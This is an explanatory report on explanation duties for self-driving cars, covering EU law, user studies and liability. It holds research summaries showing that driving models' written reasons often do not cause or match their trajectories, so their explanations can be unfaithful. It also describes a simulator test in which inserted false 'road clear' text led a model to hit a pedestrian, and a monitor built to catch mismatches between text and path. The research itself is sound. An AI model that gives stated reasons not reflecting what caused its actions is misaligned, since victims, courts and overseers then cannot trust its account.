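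Ride-hailing drivers have a stronger claim than riders because their income depends on their accounts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of several drivers. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, has since reported a fine against Uber over automated decisions that affected drivers. Uber plans to appeal and says its current systems include human review. Drivers may also be able to use Article 86, because Annex III covers systems that companies use to manage workers or end their contracts. Annex III has no matching entry for customers.

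Some insurers set premiums from data about how a customer brakes, corners and speeds. This is ordinary profiling, and after SCHUFA a separate company that calculates the driving score may have to provide the explanation if the insurer relies heavily on that score. Paying a few extra euros a month would probably not count as a significant effect, but being refused cover might. The customer would have to rely on the GDPR, because Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not motor insurance. An insurer may therefore have to explain how late braking raised a customer's premium, even though a robotaxi company may not have to explain why its car braked late and injured someone.

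An automated speeding fine has the clearest legal effect of these examples and is the easiest to explain. The authority can give the measured speed, the limit, the time and the place, and the driver can challenge each one. Article 22 of the GDPR may still not apply. The decision is not solely automated if an officer properly reviews each case, and where speeding is a criminal offence, a separate EU directive on police data may apply instead.

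### A duty written for vehicles

Lawmakers who want crash victims to receive explanations would do better to create a vehicle-specific duty to explain than to stretch Article 22. Omeiza and colleagues noted in 2021 that new national rules for automated vehicles did not directly address explanations, and they suggested extending existing regulations and standards. They want passengers to be able to request an explanation as soon as a car does something undesirable. Atakishiyev and colleagues go further and illustrate their survey with a car that explains its decisions to bystanders as it drives.

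Such proposals must specify who owes the explanation. Omeiza and colleagues expect the car to give it, but a car cannot be held responsible for a decision or pay compensation. They also point out that perception, planning and control may involve different companies, which can leave nobody clearly responsible. A rule modelled on Article 86 would put the duty on the robotaxi's operator, giving the victim one company to approach. If the operator bought its driving system from another company, it would need that company's help to explain the decision.

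Article 25(4) of the amended AI Act, as printed in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The article does not apply to cars, but lawmakers could copy the arrangement into vehicle law. For a privately owned car, the duty to explain would have to fall on the manufacturer, because the owner knows little more about the network than the victim does.

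The right could belong to anyone injured in a crash and to the close relatives of anyone killed. It would not depend on whether the car had processed personal data or made a "decision" about the victim, which would resolve most of the legal questions in the pedestrian's case. Passengers who were only frightened by sudden braking could get a shorter explanation, since fully investigating every hard stop would be expensive and mostly pointless.

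Too short a deadline would lead companies to guess. Companies in the United States already have to report serious crashes to NHTSA within five days, so a similar deadline seems realistic for the basic facts: when the car detected the person, what it classified her as, when it braked, and which software version it was running. Finding the cause through replay tests takes longer. The company could be given a few months to report those results, and would have to say if it still did not know the cause. Lawmakers could follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling both on trade secrets and on the level of detail, so that the victim learns enough to challenge the company.

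Germany may need the smallest legal change to create a duty to explain driving decisions. Its Road Traffic Act already lets people with a legal claim after a crash demand the driverless car's stored data, so lawmakers could add a duty to explain that data in plain language. A duty under EU type-approval law would apply in more countries, but that law mainly regulates manufacturers, and an explanation after a crash may have to come from an operator.

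Companies could object that anything they write for a victim may be used as evidence against them in a compensation claim. Their lawyers would then make the explanation as vague as the law allowed. An independent investigator could write it instead, using the company's records and replay tests. That would cost more and take longer, but the victim would not have to rely on an account from the company she might sue.

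## Do a driving system's explanations report what caused its actions?

A law can require a company to explain why its car braked late, but the explanation may still be false. If the driving model supplies one, researchers have to run experiments on the model to check whether the explanation reports what caused the output. They cannot judge this from the explanation alone, because a false reason can sound as sensible as a true one.

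Researchers had already found this problem with saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the network had learned. A map that explains the network should then change greatly. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from some popular refinements, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They mostly traced edges in the image, so they looked convincing whatever the network had learned. Written reasons can fail similarly if they describe the scene well but the planner does not use them.

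### Changing the words or the scene

The most direct way to test whether a vision-language-action model's (VLA's) written reasoning causes its actions is to change the reasoning while keeping the camera images fixed. If a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian makes the car stop, replacing it with one about a clear road should make the car drive on. Researchers can also remove the pedestrian from the images and rerun the model, which should change both the text and the trajectory.

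Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used both methods on four VLAs: NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, and two other research models, AutoVLA and ORION. They had 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of street scenes with questions and answers, and 349 from NVIDIA's own driving data. ORION drove only the first set, the Alpamayo models only the second, and AutoVLA both. The researchers edited each model's text in five ways:

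- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- **Swap** inserts a driving decision from another scene.
- **Mistake** has a separate language model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong, for example by turning a nudge to the right into a nudge to the left.
- **Negate** uses a fixed template to deny the decision, for example by stating that there is no need to stop.

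A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching positions on two trajectories. Each comparison used the same scene and random seed. To judge whether an edit's effect was large, the researchers expressed it as a percentage of the distance the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

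#### A worked example

Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane, and its model writes that the car is nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side. The planned path ends 1.2 metres right of the centre. This distance is invented because Manalu and colleagues publish only averages.

| Change | Distance from original path after 1.6 s (m) | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 6.4 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
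| Paraphrase | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "Right" becomes "left" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Cameras blanked | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The effect of the false text is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 metres, or 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Even an effect this small can cancel the whole manoeuvre. If the edited path ends 1.2 metres to the left of the original, the car is back in the centre of its lane. Following the text fully would have taken the car 1.2 metres left of centre, a shift of 2.4 metres, so the car moved half as far as the text required.

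Blanking the cameras gives all the models a common scale, but it compares the effect of editing one sentence with the effect of losing nearly all information about the road. A court trying to determine whether a stated reason caused the car's action would learn more from comparing the actual change in the action with the change needed to match the edited text.

### What false reasons did to the trajectory

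The table shows each edit's average effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the distances Manalu and colleagues report.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
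| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

Changing the meaning of the text moved trajectories by at most 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This maximum came from the mistake edit on Alpamayo-1.5, which shifted the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its end, where the shift was about 23% of the effect of blanking.

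AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to false text. They seem to depend more on having some text where the reasoning goes than on what that text means. With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, false text changed the planned path, while deleting the text had barely more effect than rewording it. Alpamayo-1.5 can apparently plan much the same path from the images and the car's recent motion alone, although contradictory text can still change that path. In ordinary driving, its text may therefore be true and have some influence on the decision without being necessary for it.

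Training probably explains much of the difference between the two Alpamayo models, which share a design. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. In its research on the Alpamayo family, NVIDIA had used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between text and path.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a stronger effect in a simulator. In *VLADriveBench*, they put Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty road and replaced its reasoning with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than with its own text. They then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped with its own text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the same false text had no effect. NVIDIA had not trained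 the model on this simulator's artificial images, which probably made it rely on the text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper bound.

ORION's developers did train it on images from this simulator, and its text affected its planned path. Inserting one of ORION's own texts throughout a drive shortened the path by an average of 0.437 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense still shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the original effect. An explanation can therefore influence a car's path even when its meaning plays no part.

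*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflicting result for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers gave the model five contradictory texts, calling for anything from emergency braking to a left turn, and its trajectory did not change. It stayed the same even when they also hid the images and motion history, which is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. But they tested only one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. The averages from 349 scenes are better evidence that the text has some influence.

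Giving a model's text more influence over its driving is not always better because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the model can then act on errors in the text, as it did with the pedestrian near the kerb. ORION's driving is less exposed to such errors, but its text is useless as an explanation.

### What happened when objects disappeared

For the scene test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove objects named as reasons in the model's text, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. After they discarded edits that left visible traces, 157 objects remained for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

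None of the new texts treated the missing object as still present, which shows that the models' references to objects depend on the images. But the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original text cited a truck on the left as the reason for nudging right. With the truck removed, the new text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path was nearly the same as before. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

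The test also needs a comparison with objects that should not matter. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* makes this comparison for other driving models. Masking irrelevant objects changed the models' decisions about as much as masking relevant ones, while people changed their decisions only when relevant objects were masked. If removing a truck changes a car's path no more than removing a litter bin would, the change is poor evidence that the truck was the reason.

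Disturbing the whole image gives even weaker evidence. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to the sensor input for 1,996 recorded clips. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory moved by 21.82 metres on average when its stated reason changed and by 4.13 metres when the reason stayed the same. A changed reason could therefore serve as a warning that the trajectory is unreliable. But a severe enough disturbance may alter the reason and the trajectory separately, so these results do not establish that one caused the other.

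### Whether the car goes where the text describes

Manalu and colleagues also ran a simpler check on unedited outputs. For every case in which the text stated that the car would move left or right, they looked at which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints (m) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 |
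| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 |

On these figures, the Alpamayo models' text predicts their direction about as well as a coin toss. However, the test may be unfair to the models, because many of their sideways moves are small nudges within a lane, and bends in the road can mask them. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it was nudging left to avoid a rubbish bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so a test based on the endpoint would count this as a contradiction. But the lane curved right, and relative to the lane's centre the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described.

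If the curve of the road mostly determines where a path ends, and nudges to either side are equally common on left and right bends, about half the endpoints will match by chance, which is close to what Manalu and colleagues found. AutoVLA's gap of about seven metres suggests that its statements mostly concerned turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good guide to direction. The researchers could settle the question by measuring each path from the centre of its lane.

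Yu and colleagues took the road into account when they checked 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 by hand. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because the text relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the other 100, 74 matched the planned path. With about one mismatch in four, the text can't be taken as a record of what the car was about to do. The researchers deliberately chose varied scenes, so the rates may differ in everyday driving.

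The mismatches were useful as warnings. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor that uses the shape of the lane to compare the text with the path. Its best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. A company could use such a monitor without knowing whether the text influences the driving.

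A match between a system's explanation and its action proves little about what caused the action. AutoVLA's path nearly always followed the direction given in its text, but the path hardly changed when researchers put a different decision in the text. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and instructions.

### Planning without the reasoning

If the text has little influence, the planner must rely on something else. To find out what, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same model on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving, withholding different inputs. They then scored each version's planned path for the next three seconds.

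| What the model had | Planning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, written reasoning | 92.56 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.92 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the score, while removing the motion and navigation data cut it by 38 points. The model with no visual input scored highest. This looks like the copycat problem in imitation learning.

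The result partly reflects a weakness in the test. Over three seconds, most cars continue much as before, so a planner can score well without detecting a pedestrian. When the simulated car followed its own plans, removing the motion and navigation data lowered the score by only 13 points, although other traffic still did not react to the car. Reasoning may help more in rare situations, which contribute little to an average score.

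Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of trained models. Inserting a contradictory decision from another scene lowered the score only from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they kept the images the same but mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path switched sides too, but in every output they inspected by hand, the text still correctly justified the original direction. The explanation therefore fit the road but not the path the model had planned.

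They propose that reasoning in such models is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. This explanation fits their own models well, but Alpamayo-1.5's response to false text shows that it is not true of every VLA.

### Training a model to mean what it writes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, try to make explanations more faithful through training. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. When they compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, the trajectories often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

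Their definition treats a decision as a chain:

scene → description → justification → decision → trajectory

Reasoning is faithful if each step affects the trajectory only through the steps that follow it. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the model must plan a right turn, and the images must not be able to restore the original path. This test also edits the text, but its standard is much stricter. Taken literally, it is too strict for a car, because a planner that received only the words "turn right" would not know how sharp the corner was. A practical version would let the text determine the manoeuvre and use the images to work out its exact shape.

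Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of faithfulness generally impractical to train for directly, so they train for consistency. They check five pairs: the description against the scene, the justification against the description, the decision against the justification, and the trajectory against both the decision and the justification. Each check R gives 1 for agreement and 0 for a contradiction, so

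consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

is 1 only if all five pairs agree.

A faithful explanation must be consistent, because if each step produced the next, no two steps could contradict each other. But consistency alone doesn't make an explanation faithful, since a model could plan its path directly from the images and write a separate text that happens to fit.

To apply the checks during training, the researchers built Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates whether a pair is consistent. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it reached 87% balanced accuracy overall on examples it had not seen. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a driving model for planning paths close to the human driver's and for reasoning that Pinocchio classified as consistent. They trained the driving model on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000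 scenes from Germany.

| Reward during training | Fully consistent outputs (%) | Distance from human path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate path | 43.4 | 4.17 |
| Text that agrees with expert reasoning | 57.5 | 4.28 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4 | 4.32 |

The gains were 4 and 18 percentage points in consistency. Foutter and colleagues describe them as gains of 4% and 18% in faithfulness, although they argue that consistency cannot establish faithfulness. Accuracy fell slightly, by about 15 centimetres, compared with training for the path alone.

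The Pinocchio-trained model also reportedly responded suitably to rare dangers 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. The test used 66 German scenes into which Gemini had painted hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles. The Pinocchio-trained model's text and path were both suitable and agreed with each other in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. One or two different results could have removed this advantage, and both models failed in more than 90% of scenes.

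Another weakness is that Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data, created the hazards and graded the results, so a model could improve its score by learning patterns specific to Gemini. The researchers compared Gemini with four human annotators, and it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. To show that the text now has more influence on the driving, they would need to edit the trained model's text, as Manalu and colleagues did, and check whether the path changes to match.

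### Written reasons as evidence

Suppose a car swerves right and hits a cyclist, and the company offers the text its model wrote at the time, which gives a stopped truck as the reason. A court should not accept this as the cause merely because a truck was there and the car moved away from it. Once an unchanged replay had confirmed the record, it could ask the company to repeat the replay for an independent expert in three ways:

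1. Paraphrase the text, then reverse its meaning, and compare the two over many random draws.
2. Remove the truck from the images.
3. Remove something irrelevant of similar size.

If reversing the text of a model's explanation leaves the car's path unchanged, the text probably did not steer the car. The company's reason, that the car swerved because of a truck, could still be right. The company could test this by replaying the scene without the truck, then again with the truck but without some irrelevant object. If the car goes straight in the first replay and still swerves in the second, the truck probably did cause the swerve. The evidence would come from the replays, which the company could also run on a model that writes no explanations.

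The original text is still worth keeping because a mention of the cyclist before the car swerves suggests that some part of the system had detected them, which may matter to the victim's case. An omission is much weaker evidence that the system missed the cyclist, because NVIDIA trains its models to write short texts that leave out many things in view.

A regulator has an easier task than a court because it can ask for results from thousands of scenes before the car goes on sale. A manufacturer that relies on written explanations in its safety case could report how often they match the car's path, how far false explanations shift that path, and how both figures change with each software update.

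A carmaker would have to run such tests on the exact software in its cars, because the published results come from research models, tested mostly on recordings or in simulators. Production cars may run quite different networks, such as the smaller models that NVIDIA expects carmakers to train from Alpamayo. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. It warns that a faster model may keep the driving gains from training on such reasoning but lose the link between reasoning and action. If the software writes no text, investigators would have to change the scene to find out what caused the car's path.

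## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even an explanation that accurately describes how the car made a decision is useless to someone who cannot act on it, and a false explanation may still reassure them. An explanation might lead people to trust the car, help them predict what it will do, help them take control in time, or help them contest a decision afterwards. Researchers often treat evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for another, but a passenger can trust a car more without getting any better at predicting what it will do, and a driver who correctly expects a mistake may still react too late.

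### A planner explained to its safety driver

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional tested explanations of a learned planner on a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Nature* published a later version of the work in September 2026.

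A learned planner first condenses camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the scene, then turns that summary into a trajectory. CW-Net goes between the two steps:

1. A classifier converts the summary into concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
2. The last part of the planner uses these concepts to choose the trajectory.
3. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car.

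The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and also taught it to copy the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that its driving performance differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%. He also writes that the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. If so, the concepts help cause the trajectory, unlike the output of an added decoder, which a planner can ignore.

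The tests revealed three situations that an experienced safety driver had misunderstood. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This explanation was useful because it correctly identified why the car stopped, but it did not show why the network had inferred a vehicle there.

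In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. CW-Net showed that the planner was not, and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system had braked. The driver then became more cautious around the cyclist. The correct explanation made the driver trust the planner less, which would have counted as a failure in a study that measured only increases in trust.

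The third situation involved parked cars. There the researchers used a variant of CW-Net that ran beside the planner, so its concepts were weaker evidence of what caused the car's behavior. The classifier in the 2024 version had a precision of only 23%, so fewer than one in four of the concepts it reported matched the labels. A false concept on the display points to a real fault in the driving if the planner acts on it, but with this variant the error may lie only in the classifier.

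One driver's experience is limited evidence, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken beliefs on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them, a change from fairly clear agreement to mild disagreement. People may reject a mistaken belief about the car and still be unable to predict its next move, but MIT News reports that explanations also significantly improved participants' predictions in larger online studies, which used situations recorded in Las Vegas.

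These results make prediction the best supported of the four outcomes, but they come from an experimental planner that Tomov says had "notable gaps". People have more to learn from a display when the planner fails often, so the benefit may be smaller in a car that rarely makes mistakes.

### Explaining what the car does, and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an influential early experiment with 64 students at Stanford University. Each drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang, which braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. One group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

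Drivers accepted the system more readily when it gave a reason. Those told only that the car was braking ran off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those told both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the action encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car. But giving the reason alone made no difference to driving compared with saying nothing. The other five measures, which included collisions and missed stop signs, showed no significant effect. With six independent measures, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck.

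Koo and colleagues also report that the full message made drivers more anxious, perhaps because they had too much to take in. This finding is doubtful because the paper defines higher scores on its emotion scale as more positive, but reports a higher score for the group described as feeling worst than for the group described as feeling best.

*Why Not Explain?* (Omeiza and colleagues, 2021) compared different forms of explanation in a study of 101 people. Some participants learned only what the car did. Others learned why it acted, why it did not do something else, or what it would have done in different circumstances. Explanations that gave causes improved people's understanding of driving events and their performance on tasks about them, but did not directly increase trust.

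Omeiza and Kunze add in *Explainability* that people who were told why the car had not acted differently did best in every type of event except near misses. The type of explanation mattered most in collisions and emergencies. Those told why the car had not acted differently were also the only group to make more positive comments about trust after the experience than before it. Someone whose car brakes on a clear road probably wants to know why it didn't keep going, and this kind of explanation answers that directly.

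### Vague and mistaken explanations

More detailed explanations can expose a car's mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any errors in its perception. On the other two, it named objects specifically, and got 1 of 22 explanations wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 wrong on the other. A typical error was calling a pedestrian a cyclist. None of the errors affected the driving. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and could press a button when the car made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

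| Average | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Explanations with many visible errors made passengers more anxious than vague or mostly correct ones did. Vague explanations did not make people feel significantly safer than specific ones did. The 2024 abstract suggested that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the tests did not support this. The journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), says only that vagueness did not help.

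A company could use vague language to keep passengers calm about a car with poor perception. A passenger who hears "stopping for a road user" cannot tell that the system has misclassified a child as a cyclist. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which carry no information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything from an explanation.

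Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations on a larger scale. They showed 232 people, with an average age of about 24, short videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine scenes, each in three versions with identical driving. In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The first version explained this correctly, the second gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and the third said the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

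| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the explanations lowered viewers' confidence in the driving, although the driving never changed. Whether viewers were wrong to lose confidence depends on how the explanation was produced. If it reports the information the planner used, calling a pedestrian a cyclist suggests a perception fault, and lower confidence is sensible. If a separate program wrote it, the error may have nothing to do with the planner.

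Participants were well placed to notice errors because they watched short clips and saw a correct version of every scene. Passengers looking at their phones would miss many of these errors. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study of other AI systems in which non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations without checking them. Misplaced trust is therefore most likely when an explanation sounds plausible and the passenger cannot easily compare it with the road.

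Neither experiment included a ride without explanations, so neither can show that accurate explanations increase trust compared with silence. A University of Michigan study did include such a ride. The university's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* reports that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted.

### Taking control in time

Evidence that explanations help people take control is much weaker. Kaufman and colleagues asked which option people would prefer, and Omeiza and colleagues measured only passengers' wish to take over, because the passengers could not control the car. Neither result shows whether anyone would have taken control in time.

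*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a version that presented none, in an online study of 225 people. Participants gave higher ratings and felt better informed when they had information, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation.

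*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports a simulator study in which 30 drivers controlled the car. It compared a voice agent that gave information on request with one that gave everything at once. Drivers took over faster when the system was more reliable, whichever agent they had. This result concerns the automation's reliability, so it does not show that explaining more makes drivers faster.

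*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021) called the value of advance notice with explanations an open question. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) said that researchers had not yet rigorously explored how explanations affect safety. CW-Net's safety driver became more careful, but The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that the researchers have yet to show that the insight comes early enough for reliable intervention.

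### Contesting a decision

None of the experiments above measured whether an explanation helped someone challenge what a car had done. Omeiza and Kunze describe a study that comes closer, in which explanations linked the car's action to what it had observed and to the relevant road rule. The researchers used these links to assess accountability, especially in collisions, and tested the approach with users.

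To contest a decision, an injured pedestrian must judge who is accountable, but must also find an error and persuade a company or a court to act on it. Researchers could test whether explanations help people find errors by giving participants the records of invented crashes, some with a hidden fault, and adding an explanation for half the participants. They could then compare how many people in each group found the real fault and how many wrongly accepted the company's account.

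### Whether to explain during the drive

One objection to explaining decisions during the drive is that it takes time. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to say, longer than the 2.5 seconds for which the girl was visible in the invented version of Molly's crash. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a whole takeover usually lasts a few seconds, so a driver who waits for the end of the sentence has lost much of the time available. A robotaxi passenger with no controls could not act on the information at all.

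Speech can also distract or annoy people. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested this with 41 passengers in virtual reality. On some rides, the car spoke at once about every event. On others, the researchers had chosen in advance whether it would speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or stay silent, based on the event's importance and whether the passenger was watching the road, using a phone on and off, or watching a video. Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less intrusive, and their trust did not differ. This suggests that a car can stay quiet about minor events without losing passengers' trust.

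CW-Net suggests that explanations are more useful to a person supervising a car when they teach that person the planner's weaknesses in advance. The safety driver did not need to interpret the display at the moment of danger, because repeated stops had already shown which situations the planner handled badly. A driver could learn the same things from a short review after each trip, without looking away from the road.

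Defenders of explanations also reply that the main users are engineers and investigators, who work after the event and have time to check what an explanation suggests. Eoin Kenny told MIT News that engineers could use CW-Net's output to improve the system, and the phantom vehicle near the cone gave them a specific fault to look for. This case is stronger than the one for reassuring passengers, but it rests mainly on such examples. The user studies recruited mostly students and members of the public, so they don't measure how much faster engineers find faults with explanations, or how often a plausible explanation misleads an investigator.

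## Can responsibility for a crash be settled without explaining the model?

No experiment has yet shown that explanations help an injured person contest what a car did. That matters less if the law can hold someone responsible for a crash without an explanation. Courts and regulators have assigned responsibility after several crashes in which part of the car's behaviour remained unexplained, although some philosophers think nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

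### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has that control, so people can hold one of them responsible.
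3. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted, even in principle.
4. It would therefore be wrong to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
5. Society is not going to give up such machines.

It follows that no one will be responsible for some harms. Matthias extends this conclusion from moral responsibility to legal liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument as a matter of degree, in which people become less responsible for a technology as they lose direct control over it.

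The third step is weaker for cars than it first appears, because most driving networks stop learning before they reach the road. Engineers can therefore run the exact network on any scene they think of and see what it does. But they cannot think of every scene, and nobody at Carnegie Mellon, for example, predicted that ALVINN would swerve at a bridge.

The first step is also open to challenge, because predicting a particular failure is different from knowing that failures will happen. A company that puts 3,000 cars on the road knows some will make mistakes, even if it can't tell where or why. It chose to release them and decided how much testing was enough. People can blame it for those choices without knowing what went on inside the network.

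Legal liability does not require blame. Employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes, although they cannot read their employees' minds. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for most injuries it causes, whether or not anyone drove badly. Such rules put the cost on whoever runs the activity and profits from it. Matthias's argument does not apply to these rules, because they do not depend on whether the liable party could predict the harm.

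The argument still has some force as a point about moral blame. If a company tested carefully, acted on every warning and released a car that was safer than human drivers, a rare failure might be nobody's fault. The victim would be compensated even though nobody was to blame, as already happens when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk, and a safety operator was at the wheel. The fullest public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide liability.

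Uber gave the investigators the driving system's log, video from inside and outside the car, and a playback of the sensor data. From these the NTSB reconstructed what the system had registered:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
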